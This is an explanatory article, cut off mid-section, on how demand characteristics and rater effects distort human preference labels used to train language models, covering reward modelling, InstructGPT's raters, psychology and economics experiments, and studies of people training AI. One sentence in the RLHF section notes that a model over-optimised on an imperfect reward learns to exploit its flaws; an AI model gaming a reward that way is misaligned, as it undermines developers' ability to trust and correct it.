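# Demand characteristics and rater effects in human preference data for AI training

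## How preference labels become a reward signal, and how they can go wrong

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about the output of AI systems, such as which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is on a scale. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train and evaluate their models. The raters who supply the judgments are mostly paid contractors. Psychologists and survey researchers studied such judgments long before AI developers relied on them, and found that they depend on more than the thing being judged. People pick up on cues about what the researcher hopes to see, and psychologists call these cues demand characteristics. People also differ in how strictly they score and in what they notice. Systematic differences that come from the rater rather than the thing rated are called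 rater effects.

### From a choice to a score

The standard way to train on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because most people can recognise a good answer, but nobody can write down a formula for one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an old but well-documented example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built as a forerunner of ChatGPT.

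OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written by hand for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine of the model's responses. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings. This second neural network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. Finally, the language model answered another set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step, the reward model's scores replaced human ratings.

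To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters; adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training searches for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

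$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is then 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. Training therefore converts vote shares into score gaps, and the gap reflects whatever led the 73 raters to choose A, whether accuracy, length, or a friendlier tone.

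In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted away from the version trained on handwritten answers, because a model trained too hard on an imperfect score will start to produce responses that score well because of its flaws. The penalty was small: with their setting of 0.02, a response that had become a thousand times more likely than under the earlier version lost about 0.14 points. That gap corresponds to a 53-to-47 split among raters.

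Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They still learn from the same human choices, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) extends nearly all of its analysis of RLHF to them.

### Who the raters are and what they see

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

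A rater saw the user's instruction beside one response at a time, scored the response's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed, though OpenAI dropped the ties before training. Raters had long written guidelines explaining what "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" meant, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. The guidelines changed during the project, and so did what counted as a better response. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

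Other developers use different rating screens. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic and others reduced each answer to "A" or "B" before fitting the reward model, so a strong preference counted no more than a weak one. Most developers buy the labels from vendors. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the early batches are partly thrown away while both sides work out what the instructions mean. According to Lambert, no openly released model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

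Developers now use human labels for fewer tasks. In mathematics and programming, they can have a program check the answer and reward the model only when the answer is right. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that these verifiable rewards only suit tasks whose answers are easy to check. For many other tasks, developers now use LLM judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. But people still do some of this work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that chats may enter training when users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Researchers also want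 to fit reward models to individual people or groups, which requires labels from those people. Lambert says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind today's leading models comes from humans and how much from other models.

### Labels as measurements

A preference label is a measurement. The property it should capture, such as helpfulness, is the construct. Nobody can observe helpfulness directly, so the label serves as an indicator of it. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. In classical test theory, it is the proportion of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Validity is how far the measurement captures the construct and not something else.

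*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates random and systematic error with a survey question about television. Someone who watches three hours a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. This error is random, and the two reports average to the correct figure. If everyone instead underreported by an hour because three hours sounds lazy, the error would be systematic, and no number of repeated interviews would remove it.

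Chew and colleagues split labelling error into a part due to the item (an ambiguous sentence misleads everybody), a stable part due to the rater, and a momentary part such as fatigue. They tested this on 500 items for which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, items varied most in how error-prone they were, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for labelling rounds. The same raters had also reviewed the labels two months later without knowing who had given them. When Chew and colleagues instead counted a label as an error if the rater who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters. Four raters are too few to estimate that last figure precisely, but the contrast between the two analyses is large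 and comes entirely from changing the definition of an error.

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating labelling as a branch of survey research. Ideally, a survey respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, forms an answer, and fits that answer to the options. Each step can fail. Respondents also take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing, such as settling for the first acceptable option or skipping the instructions because they think they know what the words mean. Eckman and colleagues expect raters to do the same. They expect these problems to affect answers to opinion questions, such as "which response is more helpful?", more than answers to factual ones, since people often form an opinion only when asked.

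Much of this was still hypothesis at the time, and the direct tests mostly concerned simpler tasks than comparing chatbot answers. In one test, Christoph Kern and colleagues had raters mark the same tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and randomly varied only the layout of the task. Raters who answered the two questions on separate screens flagged more of both. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, course material by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), reports that across five layouts the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% and that of hate-speech labels from 27% to 34%.

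Eckman and colleagues also worry that the traits that lead people to take labelling work may affect the labels they give, which would bias the data even if every rater is careful. Their example is a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, and so is both keener than most to label photographs of bike-lane violations and quicker to see a violation.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

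If two responses are equally good but one is longer, an unbiased pool of raters would split evenly between them. If length alone adds 0.5 to the longer response's score in every rater's mind, each rater picks it with a probability of 62% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the effect of adding more independent labels for this pair.

| Labels on the pair | Expected share for the longer response | Random error of that share (standard error) | Chance that the majority picks the longer response |
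|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48 points | 62% |
| 3 | 62% | 28 points | 68% |
| 101 | 62% | 5 points | over 99% |
| 10,001 | 62% | 0.5 points | practically 100% |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, but the 12-point departure from an even split does not. Majority voting makes the problem worse because it turns a slight preference into a near-certain verdict. A reward model similarly pools choices across thousands of pairs, so it can learn raters' shared preference for longer responses even when each pair has only one label.

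This bias skews the pooled labels because the raters share it. If half of them favored length by 0.5 and half disfavored it by the same amount, the pool would split evenly again, and more labels would bring the average closer to the truth. One rater's quirk is a systematic error in that rater's labels, but it behaves like noise in a large and varied pool. A pool of forty contractors, chosen for agreement with the same researchers and working from the same guidelines, is not especially varied.

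### What agreement between raters can establish

Developers who check the quality of their labels usually measure how often raters agree, but many do not report agreement rates. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers. OpenAI reported 72.6% agreement among its training raters and 77.3% among a separate group it had not screened, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options.

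These figures are evidence of reliability, meaning that something moves different raters in the same direction. Agreement alone can't show whether that something is quality or a shared bias. In the example above, where quality is equal, the shared pull of length raises expected agreement between two raters from 50% to 53%. If the pull were 2 instead of 0.5, they would agree 79% of the time, more than either of OpenAI's groups.

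OpenAI's test of generalisation has the same limit. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. The small gap is good evidence that the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of individual raters, but the test could not detect a taste shared by all five groups.

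Raters can also disagree without being careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent from week to week while judging a different quality, so retesting them will not reveal the problem. To find it, a developer has to ask raters how they interpret the word, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

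### Where distortions enter

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters' judgments vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. To trace what happens to a single label, suppose a user asks whether to quit a job. Response A is short and blunt, response B is long and warm, and the data contain the entry "B preferred to A".

A rater may choose B for several reasons, and the entry in the data is the same for each. The rater may have thought B was better advice. Or the rater may have gathered from the guidelines and the chat room that the company likes warm answers, and chosen B to comply, which is a demand effect. A rater with no view may have clicked because the screen required it (a non-attitude), or may have formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out, which psychologists call a constructed preference. If the developer built the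 comparison out of separate 1-to-7 scores, B may have come out ahead only because a lenient rater scored it and a severe one scored A. The length and warmth of B may also have made its advice seem sounder than it was. This is the halo effect, in which an impression of one attribute spreads to judgments of others.

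## Demand characteristics in psychological experiments

The demand effect got its name from research on hypnosis. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether hypnotised people are more obedient than people who are awake. To test this, he needed a task that people who were awake would refuse or soon abandon, but he had great trouble finding one.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes a search for a task so pointless that subjects would refuse to continue. Each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and was told to add every pair of neighbouring numbers, which took 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Orne then made the task more pointless. After each sheet, subjects picked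 up a card from a pile, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. People still continued for several hours with little sign of hostility, and explained afterwards that they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

In another demonstration, the experimenter asked acquaintances for a favour and, once they agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while people who had instead agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically responded to the same request by asking "Where?"

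Orne called this work "highly informal". He had three or four subjects in each group, and he gives no counts for the push-ups. The demonstrations show that people who have agreed to be in an experiment will follow odd instructions, but not that they bend their answers towards the result the researcher wants, since Orne was, if anything, hoping that his subjects would quit.

### The "good subject"

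Orne thought that volunteers mostly believe in science and want their session to be useful, so they care how the study turns out. After a session they often asked, "Did I ruin the experiment?" He argued that someone who wants to be a "good subject" tries to work out what the study is for and then behaves in a way that supports its hypothesis.

Orne defined demand characteristics as all the cues that convey the hypothesis to the subject. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory, and anything people say or imply during the session. The procedure is also a cue, since anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change. Cues only matter if subjects pick them up, so a design whose purpose is obvious to psychology students may not be obvious to soldiers. Orne also thought that subjects usually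 take on the role expected of them without noticing, so he did not regard their behaviour as simple faking.

Orne had some evidence for this. In his first study using the idea, which was about hypnosis, the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But he pointed out a weakness in this kind of evidence, since subjects may work out the hypothesis by watching their own behaviour.

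In a later experiment, Orne and Karl Scheibe varied the cues directly. Psychologists were then reporting striking effects of sensory deprivation, and Orne suspected that the frightening preliminaries caused some of them. He and Scheibe had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, conditions that involved little deprivation. One group first signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button" in the room. Ten control subjects had no button and were told they were the control group. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of these differences passed his lenient 10% significance threshold, but the combined result was strong (one-tailed p = 0.001).

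This is much better evidence than the push-ups, though the groups were small. It doesn't show whether the people with the panic button acted the part of a deprived subject or the button made them nervous, and Orne's concept covers both.

Orne also suspected that the most powerful cues convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. He thought that if the purpose was unclear, subjects would form different guesses, and their efforts wouldn't shift the results in a consistent direction. If it was too plain, they would notice the pressure and "lean over backwards to be honest", which could push the results the other way. He cited a parallel in Robert Rosenthal's work on experimenters who bias their own results. Rosenthal paid experimenters for "good results", expecting more bias, but got much less. Later studies, discussed below, give Orne's suspicion only mixed support.

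### Telling demand effects from their neighbours

Psychologists have used the term "demand characteristics" so broadly that a systematic review, *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012), recommended that researchers stop using it without qualification. Economists usually mean something narrower. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) study only what participants infer about the researcher's objective, and treat this as a special case of what psychologists call demand characteristics. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) similarly distinguish between demand effects, the effect of being observed, and the wish to look good.

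To separate these effects, suppose a researcher expects stress to make people drink more alcohol. Volunteers spend a week on a stressful schedule, and an interviewer asks them each evening how much they drank.

| Effect | What causes the distortion | In the drinking study |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | The participant's guess about what the researcher hopes to find | A volunteer guesses the hypothesis and reports more drinks |
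| Social desirability bias | The wish to look respectable | A volunteer reports fewer drinks |
| Experimenter expectancy | The researcher's own expectations | The interviewer hears "two or three" and writes down three |
| Hawthorne effect | Knowing that somebody is watching | A volunteer drinks less that week because somebody is counting |
| Acquiescence | A habit of agreeing | A volunteer agrees that stress makes them drink more, and later agrees that it makes them drink less |

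Here the demand effect raises the reported figure and social desirability lowers it, so the two could offset each other. To separate them, the researcher could tell half the volunteers that the study's hypothesis is that stress reduces drinking. That should reverse the demand effect without changing the volunteers' wish to look respectable.

Experimenter expectancy overlaps with demand characteristics more than the table indicates, because an interviewer who smiles at high numbers gives the volunteer a demand cue. The overlap is only partial, since an interviewer can also distort the data by rounding answers up, without influencing the volunteer.

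### How large the effects are

Researchers usually measure demand effects by telling some participants what the study expects to find, telling others nothing or the opposite, and comparing the results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 such comparisons from 52 studies, using a three-level model because results from the same study are not independent. On average, explicit cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.31. With an effect of that size, the average participant who received the cue would score higher than about 58% of those who did not.

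The effects vary widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a comparable new study would fall, runs from -0.46 to 0.89, or from a moderate shift against the hypothesis to a large shift towards it. If the effects are normally distributed, these figures imply that about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. So a researcher who suspects a demand effect can't assume that it inflated the result.

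De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard tasks from behavioural economics. They gave participants weak or strong cues about how to behave. In the dictator game, for example, a person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The weak cue was a statement that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give more than they normally would. The strong cue was "You will do us a favor if you give more". Other participants received the corresponding cues to give less.

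With the weak wording, the gap between people who received upward and downward cues averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most tasks. With the strong wording, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In the dictator game, people who received the downward cue gave 17% less than those who received the upward cue under the weak wording, and 42% less under the strong wording.

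De Quidt and colleagues also had some people make the same choice twice, the second time with a strong cue. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their answer, and 5% moved the other way. In a separate task, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to participants as a 20% raise on a piece rate of one cent per 100 points.

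Other large studies found little or no demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 people, and randomly varied what respondents were told about the hypothesis. Some got a hint, some were told the hypothesis outright, and some were told that the researchers expected the opposite of the usual result. None of this reliably changed the size of the experimental effects. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one experimental effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Among respondents from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

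*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. The experiments used the dictator game, a moral dilemma and an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

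Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested how much a dishonest researcher could distort results. They used the strong "do us a favor" wording and compared conditions with opposite cues, chosen to work against the expected result. One test involved a well-known gambling pattern, in which people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. Undergraduates priced a 1-in-10 chance of $10 at $1.87 on average and a 9-in-10 chance at $6.33, when the expected winnings were $1 and $9. To hide the pattern, the first price would have to fall and the second to rise. Students cued downward still offered $1.74 for the small chance, and those cued upward offered $6.11 for the large one, slightly less than the overall average. No directional finding disappeared or reversed, either among the undergraduates or in the online samples.

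De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* They conclude that the potential impact of demand "is limited" and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. The review is a useful summary, but it is not independent of the evidence above, because De Quidt led the study of eleven tasks and Vesterlund and Wilson co-authored the study by Winichakul and colleagues.

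### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth call the unobserved influence of what participants think the researcher wants "latent demand". Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be what people would do in two conditions of an experiment if they had no wish to please anybody, and let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the latent demand in each condition. The researcher then observes

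$$\text{measured effect} = \underbrace{(a_1 - a_0)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{(d_1 - d_0)}_{\text{difference in latent demand}}$$

They illustrate this with two versions of the dictator game. In one version the recipient knows that somebody is deciding how much to give, and in the other the recipient doesn't. Suppose a participant would naturally give $4 in both, so the true effect is zero. In the first version, the participant guesses that the researcher wants generosity, and gives $5. In the second, the participant guesses that the researcher wants selfishness, and gives nothing. Latent demand is then +$1 in the first version and -$4 in the second, and the researcher measures a $5 difference that is entirely a demand effect.

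Random assignment makes the people in the two conditions alike on average, but the demand cues still differ because they are part of the conditions themselves. If latent demand is the same in both conditions, though, it biases both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct.

De Quidt and colleagues and Mummolo and Peterson measured different things, which helps to explain why only the first study found that answers shifted. It mostly measured how far cues shift the average answer. The second measured whether knowing the hypothesis changes the difference between two conditions. Respondents can create such a change only if they know which condition they are in, which is hard to work out in a survey where each person reads only one version of an article.

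Many respondents also missed the cue. Mummolo and Peterson asked people to pick the hypothesis from a menu of six or seven options. A third of those who had received no information chose correctly. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. People who skim the instructions can't do much to fit their answers to the hypothesis. But the third who guessed correctly without help might already have been distorting their answers in the comparison group, which would make an added cue look harmless. Mummolo and Peterson checked this with people who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment and then took part in another. These people showed no significantly larger effects in the second. Even on a pessimistic reading, demand would have inflated a typical effect by two or three percentage points.

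The strength of the cue also matters. According to de Quidt and colleagues, people could infer which direction the researcher favoured about equally well from the weak and strong wordings, but they complied far more with the strong wording, which asked for a favour, so knowing what a researcher wants is evidently not enough to make most people do it. Payment can also reduce the effect of a cue. In the key-pressing task, the strong cues had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for extra effort as on people who earned a piece rate. But in other tasks, people making hypothetical choices responded to cues about as much as people playing for real money, so payment is not a general protection.

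Sample size explains some of the remaining conflict. If each experiment by Woodley and colleagues had about 750 people in two equal groups, it would have detected the meta-analysis's average effect of 0.21 about four times in five. Three null results in a row would then be very unlikely, so the effects in their tasks were probably smaller than that average. But de Quidt and colleagues found a gap of only 0.13 between weak upward and downward cues. The effect of one weak cue compared with no cue would be about half that, and an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. The null results on Prolific therefore count against moderate demand effects from a plain statement of the hypothesis, but are compatible with small ones.

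Disagreement about unstated cues is harder to resolve, because nearly all of this evidence comes from telling people the hypothesis. De Quidt and colleagues argue that an explicit statement is more informative than the hints in an ordinary study, so the response to it should set an upper limit on ordinary demand effects. That limit could be too low if Orne was right that unobtrusive cues are the strongest. The evidence on Orne's suspicion is mixed. In the study by de Quidt and colleagues, the most explicit cues had the largest effects and only 5% of people defied them, which counts against him. In one of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, people who learned the hypothesis became slightly less likely to confirm it, as Orne would have predicted, but the effect did not recur when they repeated the experiment.

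De Quidt and colleagues also compared their results with five earlier dictator-game studies that had changed the setting without giving explicit cues. Four varied whether the experimenter could tell who gave what, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, close to the 17% from the weak cues. Two of the studies found changes about as large as those from the strong cues, or somewhat larger. Anonymity may affect generosity for reasons unrelated to demand, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests that the effect of the weak cues is a reasonable guide to the effect of typical unstated cues, though it understates the effect of some.

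The studies also mostly cover single sessions with strangers. The 2012 review found only seven studies that followed participants over time outside the laboratory. Only one was an experiment, and the designs were too poor and too varied to support a firm conclusion. Researchers have also spent decades learning to avoid demand effects. In an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, Vesterlund finds that the vast majority of published economics experiments follow practices meant to suppress these effects, and says this probably helps explain why the evidence for them is so limited. A finding that demand does little harm in carefully designed experiments doesn't necessarily apply to work designed without that care.

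### Demand in a paired comparison

The same decomposition applies when a rater compares two responses from a language model. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the scores that response A and response B would get from the rater's own judgment of their quality, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be what latent demand adds to each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + (d_A - d_B)\big)$$

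Suppose raters believe that the developer wants its model to look good, and so they think a little better of everything it writes. This adds the same amount to both responses, so $d_A - d_B$ is zero and the choice between them doesn't change. If the raters were instead scoring each response from 1 to 7, the same belief would raise all the scores. The difference between two responses' scores would stay the same only if neither score reached the top of the scale.

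Suppose raters believe that the developer likes warm answers. Response A is better than response B by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so raters would normally choose A 60% of the time. But B is warmer, and the belief adds 0.6 to its score, which changes the gap to -0.2 and lowers the rate at which raters choose A to 45%. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score B higher. Shuffling which response appears on the left would not help, because the warmth moves with the response. Side-by-side comparison therefore protects against demand for higher scores in general, but not against demand for a particular feature.

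In a very similar test by Mummolo and Peterson, respondents chose between two news items with randomly assigned headlines and sources, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Some respondents first read that the researchers expected people to choose sources friendly to their own party, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite. Both sources were visible, so anyone who wanted to comply could easily do so. The statements made no significant difference to the choices. This is the best evidence here that telling people which feature researchers expect them to favor can fail to affect a paired comparison, although it comes from a short survey in which many respondents did not take in the stated hypothesis.

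Even a small effect would matter more in reward modelling than in most experiments, because a reward model learns the size of the gap between two responses as well as its direction. If a cue shifted raters' judgments towards the warmer of two equally good responses by 0.21 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis, raters would pick the warmer response 59% of the time instead of 50% under the Bradley-Terry model. At the ends of the prediction interval, they would pick it 30% or 83% of the time. These figures only convert the effect sizes into percentages, since the meta-analysis did not study raters comparing chatbot answers.

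Winichakul and colleagues found one case in which demand changed a conclusion. They asked people to divide money between a sooner date and a date one week later, and varied whether "sooner" meant today or tomorrow. Earlier research suggested that this should make no difference, but in the larger online samples, opposite cues in the two conditions were enough to create a statistically significant one. A rater comparing two equally good responses is in much the same position, because there is no difference in quality to outweigh the cue.

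## When raters respond to what they think the developer wants

Experimenters try to hide the results they hope for from participants, but AI developers deliberately give raters hints about what they want, because raters can't do the job without some idea of what counts as a good answer. Demand effects in preference labelling are therefore hard to define as well as to measure, since a label that follows the developer's wishes is sometimes what the developer set out to collect.

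### Cues in a labelling job

One page of instructions can give raters many cues about what the developer wants. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that recruits people for AI training work, is typical. Raters read that their labels will fine-tune a language model, and that the client wants to learn which responses people prefer and why. They are then told to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain each ranking by those criteria. The project lasts two months, with regular check-ins and feedback sessions.

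The client here wants to know what people prefer but has already told raters what to prefer, which puts a rater who cares most about accuracy in an awkward position. Most raters would probably follow the stated order. The written explanation adds pressure because anyone who ranks by another standard has to defend the choice in the client's terms.

Guidelines often come with worked examples. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, one 2019 project gave raters about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons. Such examples teach raters the intended standard, but if the longer response happens to win in most of them, raters may also conclude that the developer likes length. Researchers use the term "instruction bias" when people carry incidental patterns from the instructions into the data.

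Raters can infer from a question's wording whose opinion they should give. "Which best fits company policy?" may lead them to guess what the developer wants, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" may lead them to guess what the public thinks. A rater who enjoyed a crude joke might reject it when asked either question.

Many developers also mix in test items whose answers they have already decided, and drop raters who miss too many. Raters usually can't tell which items are tests, so the safest strategy is to answer every item as the developer would. Someone who needs the next batch of work therefore has a reason to avoid unusual answers, even honest ones. This financial incentive is different from a wish to please, but it has the same effect because it also makes the rater guess what the developer wants.

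When screening contractors, OpenAI preferred those who agreed with its researchers. This could have selected for people who shared the researchers' taste or people who were good at guessing it. Both kinds of rater would give the same labels on familiar material, but they might disagree on anything the guidelines did not cover.

No study appears to have measured how much test items, approval or pay shift preference labels. The nearest evidence comes from Mummolo and Peterson, who offered a small bonus for answers that supported the researchers' hypothesis. The bonus made a detectable difference in only one of their two groups of respondents.

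### Knowing that the labels will train an AI

The purpose of the work is itself a cue for raters. Those who know that a model will learn from their labels may pick the answer they think it should give everyone, instead of the one they would prefer to receive themselves.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Participants rejected more unfair offers, and so gave up money of their own, if they had been told that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

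*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 people from Prolific each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Offers of $3 or less counted as unfair. About half the participants read that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and in every round they saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but treated fair offers about the same. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

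Participants who expected to face the AI might have been acting only in their own interest, so in the second experiment, with about 335 people, Treiman and colleagues told one group that only other people would face it. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than the controls. The published test statistics imply that the gap between people who were training an AI and people who were not was roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. Both are well above the average of 0.21 for telling participants a study's hypothesis, perhaps partly because a reminder in every round is hard to miss.

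Participants gave up little money by refusing an offer. Each received 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. People accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink with larger sums. Low stakes are fairly realistic for raters, though, because choosing one response over another usually costs them nothing.

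This is less clearly a demand effect. Participants may have wanted to make the AI fair for their own reasons, they may have guessed that the researchers wanted fairness, which would be demand in the strict sense, or they may have felt watched. The 2023 instructions did not explain how the AI would learn from the choices, so participants had to supply a purpose themselves. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon. This counts against the explanation that participants felt watched, though they still knew that researchers were recording their choices. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives.

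A follow-up tried to identify those motives by making it profitable to accept unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who would make those proposals themselves and wanted money should have accepted low offers, because doing so paid a little immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence against calculated self-interest, but participants could also have deliberated and concluded that the AI should insist on fairness, or that the researchers hoped it would.

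The change in behaviour also lasted. In the 2024 work, participants returned two or three days after a session of about five minutes, learned that they were no longer training an AI, and kept rejecting unfair offers as before. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. A wish to teach the AI cannot directly explain it, because there was no longer an AI to teach, but some people may have wanted to be consistent with their choices in the first session. If raters behave the same way, a developer could not recover their ordinary judgments just by telling them that the next batch is not for training.

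People have to take in information about the training before it can affect them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested consent notices like those that privacy rules increasingly require. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, and most did not read how this would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, short and long notices produced similar reading times and changes in behaviour. Participants chose whether to read, so some of the difference between readers and non-readers may come from the kind of person who reads such notices. Still, the pattern fits the survey experiments in which many respondents missed the stated hypothesis and did not act on it.

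On this evidence, hired raters should be more susceptible than ordinary chatbot users. Raters have to study guidelines that explain the purpose of the work, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up may never have read that the chat could be used for training.

The shift need not be an improvement, even when people behave better than usual. In the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* story that Government Technology republished, Treiman gave the example of people who drive with special care while training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights, a car trained only on perfect driving might be more dangerous than one trained on how people there actually drive.

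### Showing a standard, teaching it, or asking for it

In the ultimatum game, nobody told participants how to decide. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards a particular rule for deciding, because a learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which raters turn their values into choices. If raters use a different rule, the algorithm will infer the wrong values.

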